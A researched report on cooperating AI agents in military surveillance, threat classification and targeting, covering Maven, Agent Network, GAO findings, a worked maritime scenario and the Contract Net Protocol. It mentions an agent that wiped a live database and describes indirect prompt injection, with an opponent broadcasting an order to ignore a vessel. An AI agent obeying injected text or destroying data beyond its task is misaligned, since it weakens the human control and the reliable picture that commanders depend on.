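# Cooperating AI agents in military surveillance and threat detection: human oversight and the risk of escalation

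## What cooperating agents do in military intelligence

Armed forces learn about their opponents through intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which includes satellite photographs and intercepted radio traffic. The United States has used machine learning to search this material since 2017 and later added large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. The newest systems give such models a goal and a set of tools, and let several of them share a task. Most of the field's terms can be explained through an imaginary case in which a command wants to know whether an opponent's mobile missile launchers have left their garrison.

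A drone filming a garrison's gate, a radar satellite passing at night and a station recording radio calls all do intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) work. An agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools. Asked whether any launcher has left the garrison since midnight, an agent might search the image archive, find that cloud covered the site at dawn, fetch a radar image for the missing hours, count the vehicles in the archived and radar images, and write an answer with the images attached. In a team, one agent examines the images, another examines the radio intercepts, and a third searches records of past exercises for a harmless explanation. A component called the orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results into one reply.

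If the team also ranks the commander's options (keep watching, move ships out of range, strike the launchers), it is acting as a decision-support system, software that analyses, ranks or recommends but does not release a weapon itself. "Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. For a launcher, the steps are spotting it on an image, confirming its location, tracking it, choosing a weapon, firing, and filming the site to see whether the strike worked. Software can help at any of these steps.

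A human in the loop must approve each action. For example, an officer must authorise each strike on a launcher before the aircraft may fire. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, as when a ship's defences fire at incoming missiles automatically unless an operator stops them. Both terms specify who has the authority to act, but not how long that person has to decide or how much of the evidence they see.

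### More data than analysts can view

The systems address a long-standing backlog of drone video and satellite imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that American drones in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar's imagery alone would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year.

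The other complaint is that the data was in systems that did not connect. Many sensors used their manufacturers' own data formats, and analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Radha Plumb, a former Pentagon AI chief, told Fortune (2025) that analysts would "literally swivel-chair between multiple different computers" and paste what they found into slides. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's main AI project, has estimated that analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. This is one person's estimate, and he has a program to defend, but the people who worked in these cells describe the same problem.

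A different technology addresses each complaint. Image recognition reduces the amount of imagery people must look at. Joining the databases is mostly ordinary software engineering and involves little AI. Agents are useful when a question needs data from several of the joined systems, because a person would otherwise have to query each one in turn and piece the answers together.

### The Maven Smart System

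The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software detect, tag and track objects in surveillance footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took its place and remains the main contractor. "Maven" still refers to the whole program, which includes models for automatic target recognition. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see what those models detect, along with data from many other feeds.

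At US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around anything they recognise as a possible target. Developers train such models on images in which people have marked the objects, so the models do one narrow task, and a human analyst can confirm or correct each label. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, similarly reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026) that Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to abnormal activity in near real time.

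DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* describes a public demonstration in March 2026 in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the rest of the process. The user adds a detection to a targeting workflow with a few mouse clicks. The software then proposes aircraft or other assets for the strike, which the user can compare by time to target, distance and fuel. The user selects one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same interface. This sequence covers most of the kill chain and requires image recognition, a ranking algorithm and a well-connected database, but no language model.

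Language models arrived later, through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, which read unpublished Palantir documents, lists three tools. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that a user uploads. Maven Logic lets staff build functions on a language model without writing code. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools, and comes closest to what this report calls an agent. In March 2026 Palantir published examples in which object detections from another company's AI system went into Maven, where an agent answered questions about them in plain language. In another example, an agent took detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), has said language models can take in thousands of detections, look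 for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action.

Most of this evidence comes from the vendor or from people who built the system. It shows that the tools exist and what they are for, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a targeting cell relies on them. When CSIS wrote, the tools used Anthropic's Claude, but its place in the system has been in doubt since a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms of use.

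Central Command's first experience with language models was mixed. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, its staff had many more meetings, and the command tried automatic summaries but found them unhelpful because each recipient cared about different things. In early 2024 it put a language model on its classified network, where it helped staff write code, sort what the command could disclose, and find the right passage in a document. Schuyler Moore, then the command's chief technology officer, concluded in TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches* that a language model was "a cog in a broader wheel". Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so her conclusion is better evidence of the military's early experience with them than of what it can do now.

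On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget, which makes funding steadier and cancellation harder. His order also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office. Feinberg said the aim was to establish "AI-enabled decisionmaking" as the cornerstone of the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and commands of all its services. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform.

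The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Pentagon official James Mazol (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). All the US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct forces by region or function, now have it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Defense One, 2026) describes the system's extension to logistics, supply chains and budget data, so a large share of its users may never work on targeting.

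### What the figures from Iran cover

Most accounts of Maven now cite figures from the 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury. CSIS reports that the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley said in September that it helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

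"Helped" in both statements could mean that software found an unknown launcher and proposed the aircraft to hit it, or that Maven only displayed a fixed air-defence site that planners had listed years earlier. Air campaigns usually open with targets prepared in advance, like that site. Officials have not published a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 13,000 targets an algorithm first detected, how many recommendations the staff rejected, or how many identifications were wrong.

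The role of language models is less certain still. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise locations. If the report is right, a language model helped produce target lists during a war. It need not have been an agent in the stronger sense, one that chooses its own tools over many steps, because a model answering a single query could produce a similar list. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that viewers of Stanley's demonstration had concluded that AI was running the war, and said, "It isn't." The official spoke anonymously and gave no figures either.

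### Agent Network

The Pentagon plans to use agents in targeting through a separate project, Agent Network, one of seven "pace-setting projects" named in its January 2026 AI strategy. In May, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) described the project as a plan to embed agents in command systems such as Maven. The Pentagon formally launched the project on June 25. Its Chief Digital and AI Office leads the work with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America.

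The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced the system in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir supplies the command-and-control software. Lumbra, a smaller company led by veterans of the military and the intelligence services, supplies the orchestration, which makes separate agents work as a team. The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

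By that statement, Agent Network is a decision-support system, but the word "select" is open to interpretation. Agents that narrow a hundred possible sites to three have not chosen which one to hit, but they have ruled out ninety-seven before the commander looks. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, lists "predictive targeting" and operational planning among the functions the department expects the agents to support. The announcement does not describe how the agents rank options or how much of the discarded material a commander can see.

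The project's progress is hard to establish. According to the announcement, testing and evaluation would continue "throughout development and fielding", so development and fielding were both at least partly still to come. The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, describes Agent Network on its website as agent "development and experimentation", with a range "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In the autumn the Pentagon introduced a Super Intelligence Office, apparently the CDAO under a new name. According to a release reprinted in Soldier Systems Daily (2026), existing operational programs would continue without interruption. Since June, the Pentagon does not appear to have announced that any command uses Agent Network in operations, or to have released a test result.

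Outside experts disagree about what such agents can manage. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, the word or fragment of a word that it reads or writes, so it will make something up when a task needs more computation than the tokens allow. The argument holds for a model working alone, but it is weaker for an agent that passes the hard calculation to a conventional program, which is a major purpose of tools. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had watched such systems do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but also that a company's agent had wiped a live database. A Pentagon intelligence-security official with no part in the project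 was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents, but thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

### Where agents already work

Better evidence of agents in use comes from cyber defence. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, which built agents for particular jobs such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, which draws on press reports of an army conference in October, the agents first ran operations in a sandbox, a closed test environment. The command then let them work inside the Army's part of the military network, where human operators check each agent's output and retrain the agent before its next task. The command has now "mapped out" a complete protection team of agents, but the team is not yet operating. Its commander, Lt. Gen.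 Christopher Eubank, said that no agent had yet strayed and that the Army still had to decide whether it was ready to let agents act against an intruder.

The clearest description of a team of agents in intelligence work proper comes from Danti, an Atlanta company that sells one. Danti assigns specialised agents to work on an intelligence request simultaneously. They draw on imagery, sensor data and open-source reporting, compare the sources and mark uncertainty, and the results go into a shared workspace where a person can question the evidence. ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform* reports that a cell of US Special Operations Command used the product during the exercise Trojan Footprint 26 in Europe, on commercial satellite images, shipping data and news feeds, all unclassified. The account relies on the company's own claims and includes no measure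 of accuracy.

Simpler agents have spread through staff work. A Pentagon task force built one for the officials protecting the 2026 football World Cup. It drafts spot reports, which are brief messages to a headquarters about what has just happened and where. The same team embeds with Army units and builds tools on Maven and other platforms, its leader said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. In March, Google introduced agents at the Pentagon for routine jobs on unclassified networks, Bloomberg Government reported in *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026).

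In the public record, older machine learning and language-model agents do fairly distinct jobs. Older machine learning, mainly image recognition, finds objects in Maven's video feeds and has done so in war. Language-model agents write reports, search documents, sift open sources and work under supervision on Army networks. There is no documented case of a team of agents classifying threats and presenting strike options to a commander in a live operation, only an official announcement and vendor demonstrations.

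### The GAO's review of ten projects

GAO's October 14 report comes closest to an outside inspection of this work. The Pentagon counted 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. GAO examined a selection of them, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI, and surveyed officials from ten projects.

A summary in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty lists several of the ten. Most involve recognition or the control of drones. The Army wants its future XM30 fighting vehicle to have sensors that spot and track enemy drones, the Navy is adding target recognition to uncrewed vessels, and the Space Force wants to distinguish disguised weapons in orbit from debris. Special Operations Command is developing CHAOS, a system that lets air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together. Two of the projects use agents. Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are building a system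 of agents that brings data from various sources into a single interface on top of a language model. The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents to help battalions and smaller units make decisions in heavy fighting, when supplies are short and they have lost contact with higher command. The Marine project matters most for human oversight, because higher command can't check what the agents recommend to a unit that is cut off.

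*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets of responsible AI, a set of six principles from 2021 that call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The officials were describing their own projects, some at an early stage, and GAO did not test how well any of the software performs. A team that has identified a risk may be more careful than one that has found none. The three officials' uncertainty about monitoring is harder to discount, because errors that appear only in the field will go unrecorded if nobody monitors the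 system.

The office that should help them had filled three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council where the services compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the standing of a department instruction.

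### Programs outside the United States

NATO allies also use the Maven Smart System, and in 2025 the alliance bought its own version for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations. Ukraine built a similar system, Delta, which puts drone video, satellite images and reports from troops on one shared map. Its software marks enemy vehicles in the video.

Israel's army has used two systems in Gaza that attracted far more criticism. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to strike. Lavender scores individuals by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that staff often approved Lavender's suggestions after only a brief check. The army replied that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts must verify each target independently. Both accounts describe scoring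 and data matching, which are older techniques than language-model agents.

China publishes little about what its forces have fielded. In 2024, researchers at institutes linked to the People's Liberation Army described a tool that answers questions on military intelligence and is built on Meta's freely available Llama model. The paper is evidence of interest and some technical skill, but the tool is a research prototype, and the paper does not show that any unit uses it.

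## How a team of agents builds a picture of threats

The Pentagon has said little about how the parts of Agent Network fit together. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe a general design for such systems and five imagined uses. They assembled the design from published literature and caution that a fielded system may look different. In their first scenario, software maintains the common operating picture for a group of warships, which is the shared, continuously updated display of forces, contacts and events that a command relies on. The software draws on surface radar, aircraft, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports, and chooses which of them to query next.

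The scenario treats the software as a single system and names no separate agents. The following example adds the parts of the general design and some invented details to show how one task might run.

### From a gap to a label

A watch officer instructs the system through the operator interface, which also displays recommendations and lets the officer override them. The officer has entered a single objective, which is to identify every vessel within 60 miles and keep each position less than 30 minutes old. The system has to work out the steps itself.

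At 02:10, the latest position for an unidentified vessel north of the group is 40 minutes old. The orchestrator repeatedly checks the picture against the objective, and this entry fails the check. The orchestrator then calls the language model, which interprets the situation and picks the next action.

The model's input includes the vessel's old position, a chart and a list of available sensors. An island hides the vessel from the nearest ship's radar, but a second ship to the east has a clear view. A patrol aircraft could photograph the area within 15 minutes, and a submarine may already have recorded the vessel's engine. The model proposes querying the second ship, the aircraft and the submarine. On another run it might propose only the second ship's radar, because language models can give different answers to the same input.

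The system reaches the sensors through tools, which are functions its designers allow it to call. One tool requests a radar sweep, another sends a task to the aircraft, and a third fetches acoustic recordings. The tools also set the practical limits of the system's authority. If the system can use the aircraft tool without a person's approval, it can pull the aircraft away from whatever the aircraft was watching. Richard and colleagues treat even the choice of which source to query as a transfer of decision rights, because it determines what information the commander reasons with.

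Three delegated agents, each another instance of the system with a narrower instruction, then do the separate jobs. The radar agent returns a fresh position and a speed of 6 knots. The aircraft agent finds a hull about 25 metres long in the photograph, with nets on the deck, and the acoustic agent matches the recording to a single diesel engine. The orchestrator collects the three answers and calls the model again, and the model identifies the vessel as a fishing boat. On the display, the vessel's label changes from "unknown" to "harmless". This step is threat classification, which means judging whether a detected object or activity is hostile, harmless or unknown.

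The design also counts the environment as a component. This covers the sea, the weather, the communication networks and other people, including an opponent who may try to pass off a military vessel as a trawler.

One weakness of this arrangement is that the same system finds the gaps and decides when it has closed them. If it had wrongly labelled the vessel a fishing boat at 01:00 and kept its position up to date, the entry would have passed the comparison at 02:10. The system would have sent no query to identify the vessel, and the picture would have looked complete. Richard and colleagues raise this as a difficulty for testers, who cannot judge whether a picture is complete independently of the system that produced it. The watch officer faces much the same difficulty and has less time to check the picture.

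### What the next watch inherits

At 04:00 a new officer takes over and finds the vessel already labelled. The label was still there after the change of watch because the system has a memory. A working context holds the material for the current task, while retained state carries over from one session or officer to the next. The system also draws on databases and document collections, with rules about what to retrieve.

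An agent's memory is useful because people go off duty and forget things. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) imagines an agent that marked a sector as low-threat six hours ago. When new radar data arrives, the agent finds in its memory that a similar pattern preceded an earlier ambush, and it raises its threat assessment. An officer who had just come on watch might not know about that ambush.

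The memory contains the system's conclusions as well as what the sensors detected. In the maritime scenario, Richard and colleagues suppose that the system hands over both without distinguishing between them. The new officer sees "fishing boat" and cannot tell whether a photograph showed nets or the model inferred the label from the sound of the engine. A human predecessor could explain the label from their experience that night. A language model can also give an explanation, but if nobody recorded the basis for the label, that explanation may be a plausible reconstruction.

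One remedy is for the system to attach a source, a time and a history to each item when it stores it. An officer who saw the labels "photograph, 02:27" and "inferred from engine noise, 02:15" would then know which item to check again. Richard and colleagues judge that deployed systems seldom record this information. The system has to record it when it creates the item, because it can't be added reliably afterwards. Freezing the memory in the state that testers examined would not help, since the system could no longer carry the night's events forward.

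### When agents exchange sentences

The three delegated agents could report to the orchestrator in a fixed format. The aircraft agent's message would then have fields for time, position, speed, measurement error, vessel type and confidence. It could also write a sentence such as "Slow vessel north of the island, probably a trawler." Richard and colleagues describe agent teams as using mixed formats. Free text is prominent in two of their other scenarios, one in which agents at different levels of command exchange summaries and another in which allied nations' systems report to a coalition orchestrator.

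Free text lets agents report facts that no designer anticipated, such as an engine changing speed each time a warship turned. A fixed message would have no field for this. Free text also makes it easier to add an agent to the team, because nobody has to build a converter between two data formats. Much military information is already in prose. Davidovic describes an agent that reads a patrol's report of enemy vehicles gathering near a tree line at dusk, links it to heat readings from the night before, and flags a possible threat before an analyst has tagged either item.

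The same flexibility has drawbacks. "Slow" and "probably" have no measurement error attached, so a conventional program cannot combine them with a radar reading. A program can reject a message that gives a ship's speed as 600 knots, but it has no comparable check for a misleading sentence. In the coalition scenario, each national system operates under its own rules of engagement. When one of them writes that a vessel is "hostile", the orchestrator may need to identify whose definition applies, and the summary may not include that information.

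Testing also becomes harder because agents communicate in text that one generates during the operation and another interprets. With conventional components, engineers fix the interface in advance, and testers can try every field. Testing the acoustic agent on its own shows how it responds to the testers' inputs, which may differ from what another agent on the team would send it.

Text can carry instructions as well as facts, and language models do not reliably separate the two. Researchers have shown that commands hidden in a retrieved document can redirect the model that reads it, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. An opponent who expects an agent to read intercepted radio traffic could broadcast an instruction to ignore a certain vessel, and a check of the message's format would not catch it. An opponent can also fake numbers in a fixed-format message, such as a vessel's position,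 but a number in a speed field is much less likely to work as a command.

A team can use both forms by putting positions, times and errors in fixed fields and adding a note in prose. The fields keep the numbers usable for calculation, and the note can describe anything the fields don't cover, though it could still contain hidden instructions.

### One vehicle or two

Data fusion means combining reports from different sensors and sources into one estimate of what is where. The traditional methods are statistical.

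Suppose a radar measures a vehicle's speed as 45 mph, and a camera tracking what may be the same vehicle measures 38 mph. Assume that the standard error, the typical size of a sensor's random mistakes, is 3 mph for the radar and 4 mph for the camera.

The two speed readings differ by 7 mph. If the sensors' errors are independent, with standard errors of 3 and 4 mph, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 4²) = 5 mph, so the readings are 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 standard errors apart. If the errors follow a bell curve, two readings of the same speed would differ by at least this much about 16 percent of the time. Many tests use a threshold of about two standard errors, so this difference is too small to show that the reports concern different vehicles, and they may concern the same one.

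Two reports with compatible speeds may concern the same vehicle or two vehicles in a convoy. Any two trucks on the same road would probably pass a test that compares only speed, so a real system would also compare position, heading and time before merging the reports.

If it does merge them, the more precise sensor should count for more. The standard rule weights each reading by the inverse of its variance (the standard error squared). The radar's weight is 1/9 and the camera's is 1/16, or 64 and 36 percent of the total. The combined speed is 0.64 × 45 + 0.36 × 38, about 42.5 mph. Its standard error is 1 ÷ √(1/9 + 1/16) = 2.4 mph, smaller than either sensor's alone.

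This all depends on the assumed sensor errors. If both sensors were twice as precise, with errors of 1.5 and 2 mph, the same 7 mph difference would equal 2.8 combined standard errors. Two readings of one vehicle would differ by that much only about once in 200 times, so the program would probably display two contacts. Whoever sets the error figures therefore strongly influences how many vehicles the commander sees.

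The rule also assumes that each reading is counted only once, and a poorly labelled memory can break that assumption. Suppose the system stores the merged speed of 42.5 mph without recording that the radar contributed to it. Another agent later retrieves it, treats it as an independent observation and combines it with the same radar reading. The result is about 43.5 mph with a standard error of 1.9. The estimate now looks more precise and is closer to the radar reading, although no sensor has made a new measurement. Each further round would shrink the stated error again.

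### The same speeds in a language model

Davidovic uses the same two speeds, without error figures, to illustrate how a language-model agent would handle the problem. One component describes the situation in ordinary text, for example that the team is now tracking trucks in an off-grid area. A second component reads this description along with the two speeds. It concludes that the radar and the camera are probably measuring one vehicle, and that the readings differ because the sensors have different delays and viewing angles. Davidovic opposes such agents in lethal targeting, partly because they do this kind of work so flexibly.

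According to Davidovic, older software would need hand-written rules for each pairing of sensors to reach that conclusion. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the statistical test above works for any two sensors with known errors, without a special rule for each pair. But the test treats every difference as random. Delay and viewing angle produce systematic errors, which averaging does not remove, so engineers have to model them for each type of sensor.

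Suppose the camera measures only movement across its field of view, and the truck is driving at 32 degrees to that direction. At 45 mph, the truck would appear to the camera to travel at 45 × cos 32°, or about 38 mph. The radar's reading of 45 mph would then be right, and the weighted average of 42.5 mph would be too low. An agent that identified the angle as a possible cause of the discrepancy could use a conventional program to correct the camera's reading instead of averaging the two.

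The agent could also be wrong about the cause. If the camera's records show an angle of only 5 degrees, the effect is about 0.2 mph and explains almost none of the difference. The explanation in Davidovic's example is plausible, but language models can easily produce plausible explanations, and if two trucks are mistaken for one, a vehicle disappears from the display. Agents that offer an explanation should therefore have to retrieve the angle and time stamps that would confirm it.

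A reviewer can rerun the formula and get the same answer each time, with a stated error. The agent gives a reason in words, which is easier to read, but the reason may change from one run to the next and may not be what determined the agent's answer.

The language model has a clearer advantage when some of the reports aren't numerical. In another of Davidovic's examples, drone video shows four vehicles, a patrol describes "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request is for a different number of trucks. A formula can't average a number with the word "small", but an agent could treat the mismatch as a clue that some of the trucks may be hidden or have yet to arrive.

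It is unclear how many armed forces use language models for this work. Davidovic discusses Lattice, a battle-management platform from the defence company Anduril that merges data from thousands of sensors, and finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. The example with the two speeds is also hypothetical, and comes with no data on how often an agent would reconcile such readings correctly.

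### Dividing the search by bids

In the maritime example, the orchestrator decides which agent does what. Agents can also divide the work among themselves by bidding for it. In the best-known method, the Contract Net Protocol, an agent with a task to hand out acts as manager. It announces the task, other agents submit bids, and the manager awards the task to the most suitable bidder. That bidder becomes the contractor and reports the result to the manager.

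In this example, three drones are available to search two areas, North and South. Cloud covers North, so the drone that searches it needs radar. The table gives the minutes each drone would take to reach and search an area. The figures are invented.

| Drone | Sensors | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Radar and camera | 10 | 12 |
| B | Radar and camera | 14 | 30 |
| C | Camera only | Not eligible | 25 |

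The manager announces North first and requires bidders to have radar. Drone C does not bid, A bids 10 minutes, B bids 14, and A wins. The manager then announces South. Drone A is busy, so only B and C bid, and C wins with 25 minutes. The team finishes North after 10 minutes and South after 25.

Under a better division, B would search North and A would search South, and the team would finish both within 14 minutes. The bidding did not produce this division because the manager awarded North before anyone had bid on South. A planner that considered the whole table at once would have found it.

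The protocol doesn't specify what a bid should measure. Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, suggests marginal cost, the extra cost of adding a task to those an agent already has. Suppose A may bid while it is busy, and would need 20 more minutes to fly on from North and search South. A then underbids C and wins both areas. The drones work for 30 minutes in total instead of 35, but the commander waits 30 minutes for news from South that C could have delivered in 25. Before the search begins, a person therefore has to choose whether to base bids on flight time, which saves fuel, or on completion time, which brings the news sooner.

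Bidding makes more sense when no central planner has a current table. Drones lose contact, run low on fuel and develop faults, and each has better information about its own condition than a distant headquarters. If C crashed on the way, the manager would receive no report and would announce South again. Bidding adds radio traffic, which an opponent may detect or jam.

### The research around 1980

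The protocol comes from research on sensor networks that long predates language models. Reid Smith first published the idea in *The Contract Net* (Smith, 1977) and gave the full specification in *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980). By 1980 he worked at a Canadian defence research establishment, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency was among his funders. He and Randall Davis of MIT presented the broader theory in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981), which defines distributed problem solving as cooperation among a decentralised, loosely connected group of problem solvers.

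Smith's main example was a simulated network that mapped vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes had powerful computers and no sensors, and others had sensors but little computing power. The computing nodes acted as managers and announced that they needed signal data from their area. To keep communication simple, each sensor node ranked the announcements by distance and bid to the nearest manager. The managers chose among the bids for good coverage and a mixture of sensor types. Neither side needed information about the other's criteria, and a node that won a contract could split its task and become a manager itself.

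The messages had a strict format. An announcement listed the type of task, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and a deadline, all in a simple language common to every node, so a node could check whether it qualified by matching terms. If a language model wrote the announcement in prose, whether a drone qualified for North would depend on how its own model interpreted a phrase such as "able to see through cloud".

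Smith allowed only idle nodes to bid. This reduced traffic and kept nodes from taking on too much work, but it also allowed results like the one with the drones. A manager that has already identified the right node can award it the task directly, and the node may refuse and give its reasons. The orchestrator in the maritime example assigns work in roughly this way. Smith thought the protocol best suited to problems that split into fairly independent parts, so it suits searching two separate areas better than deciding whether the contacts found there belong to one formation.

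A parallel program at MIT Lincoln Laboratory worked on the sensors themselves. *Distributed Sensor Networks* (1978) reported to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on the laboratory's work from January 1977. *Distributed Sensor Networks* (1979) presented a trial design for tracking low-flying aircraft and cruise missiles with microphones and small radars linked by radio, since none of the sensors could do the job alone. The laboratory used the design to identify problems and had no plan to build the system.

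Communication was one of the main problems. Processing the sound at a single node could take 11 million arithmetic operations per second, and the radio links could not carry every node's raw data to one place. Each node would therefore process its own signals, exchange results with its neighbours and cover the area closest to it. When the links could not carry all the reports from a sector, the nodes would send a selection. The laboratory recognised that this selection was part of the view the user received, which is close to what Richard and colleagues say about an agent that chooses its own sources. By 1983 the work had moved on to experiments, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Distributed Sensor Networks* (1983) includes a section on track segment association, which means deciding which track fragments belong to the same object.

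*The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed*, by Lesser and Corkill at the University of Massachusetts, examined how nodes could cooperate when each had incomplete and partly wrong data. A single acoustic sensor could miss a vehicle, misplace it or register a "ghost" that did not exist. Lesser and Corkill let the nodes exchange tentative conclusions. If one node detected a truck heading east, its neighbour to the east should detect a similar truck a little later, and a match would raise both nodes' confidence in their conclusions.

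They had already tried the approach with three copies of a speech-recognition program, each of which received a different part of the same utterance. The network performed well, and its results declined only gradually when up to half of the messages were lost. Bad information did more harm. A node with noisy data often reached a wrong answer quickly and sent it to the others, which took much longer to find the right answer because they spent time on the wrong one. The nodes had no good way to detect that the early answer came from the worst data.

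## The case for using agents while a commander decides

The US Department of War, many officers who use Maven, and the companies that build such systems argue that agents should search and connect data and recommend actions, while a person keeps the authority to strike. The companies have a lot of money at stake. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS. Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control.

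Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. The company has a Pentagon contract to build Thunderforge, a prototype that uses agents to help staff draft military plans, so the paper is partly a sales document. Many of the other favourable figures also come from people who built, bought or ran the systems.

### From unwatched video to a better decision

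The argument for agents starts with the backlog of surveillance data, but analysts also miss threats in the video they do watch. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article from the military's own media service, DVIDS, reports that the US Army's V Corps used Maven as a "digital spotter" to address this problem in a 2026 exercise.

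Agents can find and connect reports sooner. Scale AI gives the example of an aircraft carrier and its escorts in a crowded strait at night. Some tankers are not reporting their current positions, fishing boats have gone dark, drones are flying just above the water, and intercepted chatter hints at a missile launch inland. Together, these set off alarms on every console. Agents would compare the alarms, rank them, and turn a camera or a drone towards the most worrying contact. Connecting reports can be valuable even without AI. In Afghanistan in 2011, an earlier Palantir platform showed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

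Earlier information should leave more time for judgment. Suppose a warship detects a small boat six nautical miles away, approaching at 30 knots. The boat will arrive in 12 minutes. If the staff need nine minutes to match the radar contact with a photograph and a radio call, the captain has three minutes to decide. If agents can do this in one minute, the captain has 11, which may be enough to hail the boat, change course or send a helicopter to look. Scale AI similarly claims that alerting agents provide "time for the right decisions".

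The extra minutes could also save the people in the boat if they turn out to be fishermen. A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained to Manson that people who say AI will save lives never specify how. Extra time to decide is one possible answer. CSIS points out another, which is that Maven can show civilians' locations and targets on the same screen. The Department of War lists "the reduction of collateral risk" among Agent Network's priorities, but its announcement gives no figure for the expected reduction and no method for measuring it.

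In the last step, a person decides. An earlier system called Raven Sentry worked this way. According to *Raven Sentry Employing AI for Indications and Warnings in Afghanistan*, it used satellite images, news reports and social media posts to predict which areas insurgents might attack, and analysts then examined those areas. A false alarm from such a system mainly wastes analysts' time.

Supporters mean different things when they say that a commander decides. The Department of War's promise about Agent Network covers every decision. Scale AI also writes that "the commander still decides", but it wants to move people from "in the loop", where it thinks they stall action, to "on the loop". It adds that systems may need to operate fully autonomously for extended periods when an opponent jams communications.

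### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. Soldiers find possible targets, check that they are lawful, rank them and assign them to firing units. In the later stages, these units fire live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a US targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team at Georgetown University interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise.

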